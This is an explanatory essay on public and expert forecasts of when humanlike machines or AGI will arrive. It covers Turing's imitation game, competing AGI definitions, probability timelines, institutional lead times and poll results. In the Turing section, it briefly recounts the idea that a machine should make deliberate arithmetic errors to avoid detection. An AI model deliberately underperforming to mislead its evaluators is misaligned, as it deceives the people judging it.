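# Public expectations of humanlike machines and how predicted arrival dates shape institutions

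## What counts as a humanlike machine, and what is a timeline?

A humanlike machine resembles people in its body, in the work it can do, or in having an inner life. People imagined such machines long before engineers built computers, and many have a belief, often vague, about when the machines will come. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers call this belief a timeline. Timelines matter outside the laboratory because a research funder, a parliament or a church may have to decide what to do about a machine years before anyone knows whether it is coming.

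### Body, work and inner life

A machine can easily have one of the three kinds of resemblance without the others. An animatronic figure in a theme park, with soft skin, a moving face and a decent handshake, resembles a person in body, but it could not do anybody's job, and no visitor seriously thinks it has feelings. A program that drafts contracts on a server does work that people do, but it has no body, and its skill with contracts does not prove that it feels anything.

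Inner life means feelings, sensations and a point of view. It is the hardest of the three to illustrate because there is no test for it that everyone accepts. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing thought that somebody might possibly build a machine that enjoyed the dish, but that trying to would be idiotic. A metal box that enjoyed strawberries and did nothing else would have an inner life without a human shape or any marketable skill.

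A person who asks when humanlike machines will arrive is asking at least three questions, and a good answer to one may be useless for the others. A care home that wants a robot to lift patients needs to know when machines will have bodies that can do it. An accountant worried about her job needs to know when machines will be able to do her work. On many ethical views, whether a machine could be wronged depends on whether it has an inner life.

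### Turing's imitation game

Turing's paper opens with the question "Can machines think?", but he drops it within a paragraph. He wrote that answering it from the ordinary use of "machine" and "think" would amount to something like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. He instead proposed a game in which a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and sends both typed questions. The man tries to mislead the interrogator about which of them is which, and the woman tries to help the interrogator get it right. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, so the interrogator must tell a machine from a man, which is closer to what people now mean by the Turing test.

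Because the answers in Turing's contest are typed, the machine's body doesn't count. Turing saw little point in making a thinking machine "more human" by dressing it in artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise it for failing to shine in beauty competitions. The questions can still cover a very wide range of subjects. His examples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and an addition sum. (The sample answer to the sum is wrong by 100. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game well would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.) But the interrogator may not demand practical demonstrations, so a machine could win without being able to do physical tasks such as making a bed.

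Turing considered the objection that the imitation game is unfair to machines, because a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but do it so differently from a person that it loses. He called this objection very strong and answered only that nobody need worry about it if a machine does win. A loss therefore shows rather little about whether a machine can think, although a win is meant to count for a great deal.

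The other serious objection concerns inner life. Turing quoted a Professor Jefferson, who would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written the sonnet. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this standard would stop anyone from knowing that other people think, since a person could be sure only by being them. In practice, he wrote, people follow a "polite convention" that everyone thinks. He then imagined an oral examination in which a sonnet-writing machine defends its choice of "summer's day" over "winter's day", and doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that kept giving such answers.

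The reply works well against somebody who doubts all minds except their own. It works less well against somebody who credits other people with feelings partly because they have the same kind of body and brain, since a machine that talks sensibly still lacks that shared biology. Turing thought his question could be answered without solving the mystery of consciousness. The game is best understood as a test of conversational ability that deliberately excludes the body and leaves the question of inner life to convention.

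He also predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. The 70 per cent figure was part of this forecast, not a proposed pass mark. Unlike many later predictions, this one can be checked, because it includes a test, a level of performance and a rough date.

### AGI and superintelligence

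Most predictions now use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means an AI system that can do most or all intellectual work about as well as people. Published definitions vary. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists several types that the AI company Google DeepMind found in the literature in 2023. Some concern ability, such as human-level performance on cognitive tasks or economically valuable work, and one requires consciousness. Physical abilities get less attention. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has described AGI as able to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this seems to leave out physical tasks such as getting from place to place.

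Applying two definitions to the same system shows how much the choice of definition matters. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, the paper uses a theory of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. It divides cognition into ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory storage, and deliberately leaves out motor skills. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total score, and a system that scores 100 per cent qualifies as AGI.

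GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57 per cent, so it is not AGI on this definition. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Because the ten abilities are weighted equally, a system that was perfect at the other nine but could not store new long-term memories would score 90 per cent.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite verdict about models of that generation in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. Erika Johnson, summarising the argument for the University of California, writes that they look for increasingly demanding evidence, much as people do when they judge one another's intelligence. At the lowest tier, a system holds an adequate conversation, at about the level of Turing's test. At the expert tier, it wins gold medals in academic olympiads and solves doctoral-level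 problems in several fields. The top tier requires revolutionary discoveries, but a system can count as generally intelligent without reaching it, since few humans do. On this account, leading language models already meet the lower two tiers. The comment, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, says that "by reasonable standards" such systems are "generally intelligent".

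Both sides can be right about what GPT-5 can do and still disagree about whether a gap in its abilities disqualifies it. The lenient view has some merit, since a person whose amnesia prevents new memories from forming is still intelligent. But an employer who wants a colleague that learns the job over six months will care a great deal about GPT-5's score of zero for forming new memories.

OpenAI's charter sets another bar, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that a system must handle many kinds of work and be independent enough to do it without a person directing each step. The Hendrycks definition leaves out independence and, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, does not settle whether a system may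 wait for a prompt before it performs. A machine that never did anything unasked might therefore score 100 per cent on the Hendrycks scale but fail OpenAI's test.

These differences surfaced in public in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people would one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived without defining it, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the Hendrycks definition, answered that such an announcement muddies the debate and that Astra still falls short of conventional definitions. More testing of Astra cannot settle the argument by itself, because the participants have not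 agreed on what the tests should show.

Superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, means an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers can't tell exactly when they enter the cloud, but they know when they are well below it and when they have come out on top. Ord concludes that the terms are useful for planning from a distance but much less useful near the threshold, and he thinks it is already debatable whether AI has reached AGI. That seems right, but it leaves a problem for anyone who has to write the term AGI into a contract.

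### A timeline is a spread of probabilities

In conversation a timeline is often a single year. A forecaster who is unsure, as every forecaster of AGI ought to be, does better to spread probability over many years. Take an invented forecast, made in 2026, for the arrival of AGI on some agreed definition:

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived | Chance that it has not |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 (4 years) | 20% | 80% |
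| 2038 (12 years) | 50% | 50% |
| 2055 (29 years) | 80% | 20% |

The median date, here 2038, is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The last 20 per cent of the probability covers everything after 2055, including the possibility that AGI never comes. If "never" has any chance, an average arrival date does not exist, which is one reason forecasters prefer medians.

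Three newspapers could accurately report the forecast under the headlines "AGI could be here in four years", "Even odds of AGI by 2038" and "AGI may still be missing in 2055". Someone who saw only the first might abandon a long degree course, while someone who saw only the last might reasonably stop thinking about the subject. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines has this form. People who stress the early years say that a fast arrival is possible and would matter enormously, while more cautious people say that a later one is more likely. A single probability distribution can support both claims.

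Giving only one year can badly misrepresent a forecast. Ord describes the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval, which leaves a 10 per cent chance on either side, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own median, for AI powerful enough to transform the world, is 2038, but he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

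Some publishers of forecasts show the spread of predicted dates. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, showed a median of April 2030 in a copy from early 2025, with a 25% chance of a date before October 2026 and a 25% chance of one after April 2038.

The median also moves later as years pass without AGI. Suppose that 2030 ends without it and the invented forecaster has learned nothing else. The 20 per cent assigned to the early years is ruled out, so the forecaster scales the remaining 80 per cent up to 100. The new median is the date by which half of that 80, or 40 points, has accumulated. The years to 2038 supply 30 points, and if the forecaster spread the next 30 evenly between 2038 and 2055, the other 10 take about six more years, which puts the new median at roughly 2044. The forecaster has applied the original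 distribution without changing any opinions, although to a journalist this looks like quietly pushing back a failed prediction.

A timeline also needs a clearly defined event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates three events that people confuse. The report was largely drafted by language models and checked by its authors. The first event is when a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. The second is when businesses and the public later use it widely. The third, later still, is when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The wording of the question also affects experts' answers.

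### Institutions and lead times

An institution here is a lasting body that makes decisions through set procedures and whose decisions bind or influence other people. Research councils, churches, legislatures, courts, ministries, investment funds and large employers all qualify. A private person can change plans within hours of hearing an alarming forecast, but a legislature has to draft a bill, debate it, pass it and usually give those affected time to comply.

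A measure's lead time is the time from starting work on it to having it in force. An institution can use a forecast by comparing it with this lead time. If F(t) is the chance that the machine arrives within t years, then a measure begun today with a lead time of L years has a 1 − F(L) chance of being in force before the machine arrives. On the invented forecast, a rule that takes four years has an 80 per cent chance of being ready in time, and a reform that takes twelve has a 50 per cent chance. If the institution waits eight years before starting on the four-year rule, the rule will not be in force until twelve years from now, and its chance of being ready in time falls from 80 to 50 per cent.

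Ord applies the same reasoning to writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so a book would have roughly a four in five chance of coming out in time. He once thought it was too late to write another.

Preparing too early can also be wasteful. The invented forecast gives a one-in-five chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2055. An institution that had already prepared would have to keep paying officials in the meantime, and its rules might fit a machine that nobody ended up building. Planners need more than the median to weigh that waste against the danger of being late. Institutions also need to plan around the right event. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should follow capability, because a dangerous system can do harm before it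 is widely used, whereas labour and education policy can follow economic effects, which leave more time to observe and adjust. A security agency and a school board could therefore accept the same AGI forecast and still face deadlines many years apart.

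## When does the public expect humanlike machines to arrive?

Pollsters often ask people whether they like or fear AI, but only occasionally ask when a machine will be able to do what people do. The few answers vary widely. In 2024, fewer than one in twenty Swedes expected machines to do every type of job as well as people within five years. In 2025, about half of American adults expected AI to reach the level of human experts within two years. Much of this gap probably comes from differences between the polls, which described different machines, offered different answer choices and recruited respondents in different ways.

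### An early American survey

The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and published the results in 2019. The forecasts appear in *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They described a machine that resembles people in the work it can do. It performs almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each, excluding tasks that law or custom reserves for people, such as jury service. Each respondent gave the probability that somebody would build it within 10, 20 and 50 years.

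The median American respondent put the probability that humanlike machines would arrive by 2028 at 54 per cent, rising to 70 per cent by 2038 and 88 per cent by 2068. For 2028, a quarter of the sample put the probability at 30 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 70 per cent or more.

Zhang and Dafoe also combined the answers into a single forecast. They fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three probabilities and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 per cent in 2026. That year has come, and it would be hard to claim that the machine has arrived, because it would have to do almost all economically relevant tasks, and a great many of those need hands. The method is also biased towards eventual arrival, because a gamma distribution always climbs to 100 per cent and so cannot represent a person who thinks the machine may never come.

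### What Swedes expected in 2024

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, three sociologists at Umeå University, ran a more careful survey, which they report in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025). They invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to answer online and posted a paper questionnaire to those who had not replied. Between 24 June and 21 October 2024 they collected 1,026 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 25.4 per cent.

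They asked about six developments, each in two steps. One question, for example, asked whether AI will bring about machines that "can perform all types of jobs as well as humans". Only people who answered that it will then chose a period, from less than one year to more than 20. The sociologists counted everyone who answered "will not" as "never". Four of the six results, with some periods merged, look like this:

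| Development (% of respondents) | Within 5 years | 6–10 years | 11–20 years | More than 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 22.1 | 35.2 | 21.2 | 4.1 | 17.4 |
| Major increase in unemployment | 9.0 | 18.8 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 59.1 |
| Machines that do all jobs as well as humans | 4.8 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 71.6 |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 3.1 | 6.4 | 13.7 | 10.8 | 66.1 |

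Only 28.4 per cent expected machines that can do all jobs, the lowest figure for any of the six developments. Most Swedes thought such machines would never come. Of those who did expect them, about four in five gave a date within 20 years and nearly half gave one within ten. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's abstract, which says that Swedes projected AGI, its term for these machines, beyond 20 years.

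### How firm are these beliefs?

The last two rows of the table show, oddly, that more Swedes expected superintelligent machines that people cannot control (33.9 per cent) than expected machines that match people at every job (28.4 per cent). At least 5.5 per cent of respondents must therefore have expected the former but not the latter, and the share is higher if some respondents expected only the latter.

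These answers can be reconciled because superintelligence concerns intellectual tasks, and a machine could outthink every human strategist without being able to deliver a baby or cut hair. "All types of jobs" is also a strict standard, and some respondents may have thought that nobody would ever accept a robot as a priest.

I doubt, though, that many people filling in a questionnaire reasoned this way, and the other answers suggest a simpler explanation. Fors Connolly and colleagues used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers. In the largest group, about 47 per cent of the sample, nearly everyone expected medical advances and only 11 per cent expected uncontrollable superintelligence. In the next largest, about 42 per cent of the sample, 65 per cent expected it, and similar proportions expected mass unemployment and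 a serious deterioration of democracy. The words "impossible for humans to control" describe a danger, and people who expect AI to go badly tend to agree with several dangers at once. (The reverse is possible too, since somebody convinced that superintelligence is coming has good reason to worry about jobs and democracy.)

Of the people who expected a machine that could do all jobs, 19 per cent thought it was more than 20 years away, compared with 32 per cent of those who expected an uncontrollable superintelligence. This difference makes sense if superintelligence is harder to build.

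Americans' answers are harder to reconcile. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 adults in late October 2025. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, 61 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, but 63 per cent thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can no longer control it. Since these figures total 124 per cent, at least 24 per cent of the sample must have called both likely. Some of them may use "somewhat likely" to mean "I wouldn't rule it out". Others probably judged each statement on its own and never compared the two.

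Surveying the same people twice can show how firm their expectations are. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two waves of a survey of American adults, with 1,330 respondents in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. 1,241 people took part in both. The Center asked what impact AI will have on the United States over the next ten years, but not when any machine would arrive. The totals hardly changed, with 42 per cent expecting a negative impact in the spring and 39 per cent in the summer, a difference well within the margin of error.

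Individuals' answers changed more than the totals suggest. The correlation between a person's spring and summer answers was 0.64, where 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second and 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to others. Opinions about AI's impact were about as steady as people's reports of how often they used AI, which had a correlation of 0.66. Predicted arrival dates are probably less steady, because a date is much more specific than a feeling that things will go well or badly, and most people have had less occasion to think about one.

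So institutions should treat these polls as decent evidence of how hopeful or worried people are, but as much weaker evidence that people hold a considered forecast.

### American polls from 2023 to 2026

*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) reports an online poll of 2,052 American adults, which the research company Public First ran from 8 to 19 March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The report gives inconsistent figures for when respondents expected human-level AGI. Its summary gives an average expectation of 2023–2029 and puts the share who thought AGI already existed at 28 per cent, while the main text gives a median of 2030–2039 and a share of 21 per cent. Only 12 per cent thought AI could never be as smart as a human.

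The soonest dates come from a poll published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tight limits on advanced AI. The institute summarised the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Bryson Gillette, the firm that carried out the fieldwork, interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them through text messages and a panel (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents read short descriptions of "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI", and 49 per cent then said that developers would produce expert-level AI within two years. The same proportion expected superhuman AI within five.

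The institute describes the first of these figures as the view of "the majority", although 49 per cent is less than half. The sponsor's campaigning doesn't make the figures false, but the sponsor did choose the questions asked alongside them. The published report covers the benefits and risks of advanced AI before timelines. If the questionnaire followed the same order, respondents had already spent several minutes imagining such systems before estimating when they would arrive, which may have made their arrival seem closer.

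Here are the four surveys that asked about arrival:

| Source | Respondents | Machine described | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 2,000 US adults, 2018 | Beats the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | Median respondent gave a 54% chance by 2028 |
| Dupont and colleagues | 2,052 US adults, March 2023 | Human-level AGI | Median of 2030–2039 (main text) or 2023–2029 (summary) |
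| Fors Connolly and colleagues | 1,026 Swedish adults, June–October 2024 | Does all types of jobs as well as humans | 13% within ten years, 72% never |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | "Expert-level AI" | 49% within two years |

Several large polls on AI appeared in the autumn of 2026, but their published results cover its danger and speed rather than when humanlike machines will arrive. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 per cent chose "too fast" in a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a September survey of 2,051 adults in which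 most people wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which a third of respondents saw a high risk of human extinction. These figures can't be converted into a timeline, since a person can think that AI is moving too fast and still not expect humanlike machines until 2060.

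A question that pollsters have repeated gives better evidence of a shift. For Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, pollsters asked 1,004 registered voters how much AI will change the way people live in the next few years. Between 28 February and 2 March 2026, 53 per cent answered "a lot", up from 43 per cent in 2023. In a Quinnipiac University Poll from March 2026, a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Neither question was about humanlike machines, but together the answers suggest that Americans now expect large changes sooner than they used to.

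### Why the polls disagree

Wording is probably the largest cause. The Swedish question requires a machine that can do every type of job, so a respondent who thinks of a single exception has reason to answer "will not". "Expert-level AI" is an easier standard, and somebody who has watched a chatbot explain a blood test may feel that it has nearly been met. Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that their phrasing may have made people more sceptical. They point out that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 when asked about machines that outperform people at all tasks, but 2116 when asked about the automation of all occupations. That 69-year gap among specialists suggests that wording can shift the public's answers too.

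Even a small change in a question about jobs can change how people answer. In Public First's 2023 poll, 45 per cent of American workers thought that within a decade an AI could do their job better than they could, but only 29 per cent of respondents believed that their job would disappear completely if that happened. People seem, sensibly, to distinguish between an AI being able to do their job and an employer eliminating it.

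Pollsters also differ in how they treat "never". Suppose that two polls each ask 100 people for the year in which a certain machine will arrive, with these invented results:

| Answer | Poll A | Poll B |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20 people | 20 people |
| 2040 | 20 people | 15 people |
| 2060 | 20 people | 10 people |
| Never | 40 people | 55 people |
| **Median of those who named a year** | **2040** | **2040** |
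| **Median of all 100** | **2060** | **Never** |

The median is the middle answer when all answers are ordered from earliest to latest, with "never" last. In Poll A, the median is 2040 among the 60 people who named a year, but 2060 when the 40 who answered "never" are included. In Poll B, a majority answered "never", so that is the median. A pollster who asked only believers for a date would report 2040 for both polls and miss this difference.

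Sweden resembles Poll B. Among the 28 per cent who expected machines to do all jobs, the median expected date was just over ten years after the survey, around 2035. Both "Swedes who expect humanlike workers expect them by about 2035" and "Seven in ten Swedes say machines will never do every job" would be accurate headlines. Fors Connolly and colleagues deserve credit for reporting the "never" answers, which make both readings possible. The Future of Life Institute's summary does not report how many Americans thought expert-level AI would never arrive.

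The two sets of figures from Public First might also differ because one leaves out some respondents. If a quarter of the sample had said "never" or "don't know", 21 per cent of all respondents would be 28 per cent of the remainder. Leaving out those who said "never" would also make the median earlier. This is only a guess, because Dupont and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

Some people have no view, and not all polls offer that as an answer. When the Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 American adults about AI's effect on human skills such as creative thinking, between 16 and 20 per cent said they were not sure. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a third were unsure whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, and compared them to undecided voters. The Swedish questionnaire offered only "will" and "will not",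 and about 9 per cent of respondents gave no usable answer on the all-jobs machine. Others with no opinion presumably picked a side, and "will not" is the natural choice for a machine that nobody has seen. The 72 per cent who said "never" may therefore include many people who had no opinion.

Other respondents think humanlike machines have already arrived. In a poll that YouGov (2026) ran for the *Economist* in late May and early June, 14 per cent of Americans aged 45 and over said AI is better than humans at thinking and reasoning, and another 17 per cent said it is about the same. Someone who thinks this and has to give a future date for expert-level AI will naturally pick the earliest option, so some of the Future of Life Institute's 49 per cent may have been describing the present.

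How pollsters find people can also affect the results. A random sample is drawn from a list of the population, so everyone on the list has a known chance of being invited. An ordinary online panel consists of people who volunteered to take surveys. Pollsters can weight a panel to match the country's mix of ages, sexes and regions, but weighting does not correct for any enthusiasm for digital technology that led people to join. Probability-based panels, like Annenberg's, are a compromise in which pollsters recruit members at random and then question them online.

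The Swedish survey has the best sampling, with random selection and paper forms, although three-quarters of the people invited did not complete it and they may care less about AI than those who did. Bryson Gillette drew part of its sample from a panel, says it selected all respondents at random, and reports a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. That margin covers only random sampling error, not the effect of describing a different machine or leaving out an answer. I doubt that sampling alone explains the gap between the 5 per cent in Sweden who expected arrival within five years and the 49 per cent in America who expected it within two. Most of the gap probably comes from the questions, and some from the extra year of AI progress.

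### The public and the experts

In 2018 the public expected humanlike machines much sooner than specialists did. The public's combined forecast in Zhang and Dafoe's survey reached a 50% chance by 2026, while that of AI researchers in an earlier survey by Katja Grace and colleagues reached it by 2061. The computer scientist Toby Walsh also found a gap, with median forecasts of 2061 among experts and 2039 among readers of a news article about AI.

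The groups did not always answer the same question. The researchers in Grace's survey were asked about machines that beat all humans at all tasks, while the public was asked about machines that beat the median human at almost all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this difference could explain such a large gap, citing a 2017 pilot survey in which Americans gave a 44 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2027. But the pilot described a system with the intelligence of an average human, which is also less demanding than the researchers' definition. Americans gave early dates under both lenient definitions, but neither survey tested what they would have said under the strict one.

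More recent data, however, suggest that the public expects slower AI progress than experts do. The public opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses data from a forecasting panel that asked AI experts and members of the public the same questions. On questions about what AI will be able to do, the two groups agreed in only 9 per cent of cases. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71 per cent of the time. Experts' predictions for AI scores in 2030 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, were 25 percentage points higher than the public's. Experts also gave a 30-point higher probability that AI would have changed the world on a historic scale by 2040.

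In the body of the chapter, experts expect generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, about 8 points more than the public expects. One of the chapter's headline comparisons gives the figures as 80 per cent for experts and 10 per cent for the public, but the 80 is almost certainly a mistake.

The reversal since 2018 has at least two possible explanations. The first is that experts now predict much earlier dates, so the public could expect later dates than the experts even if its own views have barely changed. The second is that the questions are different. The panel asked about many specific quantities, such as the share of taxi-style rides in driverless cars, and people who have seen few driverless cars will naturally guess low. Zhang and Dafoe asked for the probability of a single dramatic event, and a person with little to go on may answer "about fifty-fifty",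 which implies an early date if the period is only ten years. One result in the Stanford chapter fits this second explanation. The public gave a higher probability than the experts to another single dramatic event, AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems (a short list of famous unsolved questions in mathematics).

### Education, gender and country

Education is more clearly linked to what Swedes expect of AI than to when they expect it. People with some education beyond secondary school had 2.56 times the odds of being in the optimistic group rather than the sceptical one. But among those who gave dates, neither education nor gender correlated significantly with any of the six dates. Older Swedes tended to give earlier dates for mass unemployment and uncontrollable superintelligence, though the relationship was weak.

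Earlier studies had found men more optimistic about AI than women. But in Sweden, men had about one and a half times women's odds of being in the ambivalent group, which expects both medical advances and serious harm, rather than in the optimistic group.

People with more technical knowledge tend to expect slightly later dates in both countries. Swedes who rated their own knowledge of AI highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence later, although the correlation was only 0.14. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the 195 people with degrees in computer science or engineering gave a median chance of 73 per cent by 2068, compared with 88 per cent for everybody else. The medians for 2028 were closer, at 50 and 54 per cent, so the main difference was that those with technical degrees were less sure of eventual success.

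Comparisons across many countries exist only for vaguer expectations. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, and some of the results appear in the Stanford chapter. More than 80 per cent of respondents in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. North Americans and Europeans were less excited and generally more nervous. Sampling may explain some of this contrast. According to the chapter's discussion of a different international survey, online samples in emerging economies, such as Nigeria, can contain too many young, urban and educated people. But according to that survey's own report, the differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education, so sampling is unlikely to explain all of the contrast. Ipsos also did not ask respondents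 when a machine would be able to do their jobs, and those who expected AI to change their lives may have been thinking of smaller changes, such as a better phone.

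## How do people's pictures of these machines differ from what exists?

Most people who tell a pollster when humanlike machines will arrive probably base their picture of those machines on films, news photographs, robot videos and chatbots. Some of these sources make machines look more capable than they are. For example, a robot that seems to act on its own in a video may have a person steering it. But surveys give little support to the common idea that the public believes chatbots have feelings. On intellectual work, the public seems to expect less of machines than specialists do.

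### Stories and press pictures

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which Britain's science academy produced with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, traces humanlike machines back to the *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus has servants made of gold who can think and speak. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers destroy their masters.

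Most fictional machines have human bodies, and the Royal Society offers three explanations. People think of themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings in human form. Writers often give machines human jobs, as with C-3PO, the translator in *Star Wars*, and films need actors. Only the second explanation has much to do with engineering, since a machine that takes over a person's job may have to reach the same shelves. Some fictional machines have no human body, such as the Minds that govern society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels.

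British newspapers usually illustrate articles on AI safety with the Terminator, the killer robot from the film series, and stock photographs tend to show a white plastic man. The best-known intelligent machine in Japan is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat, so people don't have to picture such machines as threatening. These observations come from four workshops with more than 150 experts. The workshops are a good source of explanations, but nobody there systematically counted the pictures.

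The alarm also predates the Terminator. When engineers showed the public a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb", according to Oxford University Press (2018). Newspapers also warned that thinking machines would make many workers redundant. The ACE had no face or limbs, so a machine evidently doesn't need a humanlike body to frighten people.

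Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the Leverhulme Centre examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and found four hopes, each with a matching fear. The hope of a life without work, for instance, comes with the fear of being redundant. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal put all eight hopes and fears to British adults in an online survey of 1,078 people. The table leaves out respondents who had never heard of AI, because they were not asked these questions.

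| Idea | Had heard of it (%) | Thought it likely (%) | Thought it unlikely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope: computers make daily life easier | 53 | 48 | 5 |
| Fear: machines replace people in jobs and relationships | 55 | 35 | 12 |
| Hope: smarter weapons strengthen the military | 30 | 42 | 7 |
| Fear: computers become more powerful than people | 44 | 30 | 16 |
| Hope: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16 | 18 | 26 |
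| Fear: people prefer AI's company to each other's | 20 | 18 | 25 |
| Hope: AI medicine lets people live forever | 19 | 19 | 28 |
| Fear: people become more machine than human | 13 | 12 | 30 |

More people knew the idea that computers might overpower humanity than the idea of smarter weapons, but more thought smarter weapons were likely, so familiarity alone did not determine what people believed.

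Cave and colleagues also asked how respondents would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42 per cent described computers doing something like thinking or learning, and 25 per cent mentioned robots. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, two of whom named *The Terminator*. This is thin evidence for the common claim that Hollywood has distorted public beliefs, though a film can shape someone's picture of AI without coming up in their answer. The researchers worry that people who picture an armed robot may overlook a biased algorithm, which has no physical form.

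Experts' pictures can go out of date too. In 2018 the Royal Society wrote that humanlike AI "may take decades or centuries, if it is ever possible at all". In 2026, Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that language models were already generally intelligent. They may be wrong, but a science communicator who used the 2018 sentence today to calm an anxious audience would be relying on a disputed claim.

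### ELIZA and anthropomorphism

People can misunderstand a chatbot even after using it themselves. The classic example is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he built it as a platform for research into human-machine conversation, and that it became famous as a chatbot largely by accident.

ELIZA worked by rearranging the user's own words (Weizenbaum, 1966). It scanned each typed sentence for keywords and gave priority to the highest-ranked one. Each keyword had patterns, and each pattern had ready-made replies with a gap to fill. One pattern matched any sentence with "you" followed later by "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", the program took the word between those two, "hate", and put it into "What makes you think I … you". The same rule would have worked for "admire" or "owe". If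 the program found no keyword, it made an empty remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because patients accept a therapist who seems to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, so they credited the program with knowledge and insight that they had supplied themselves.

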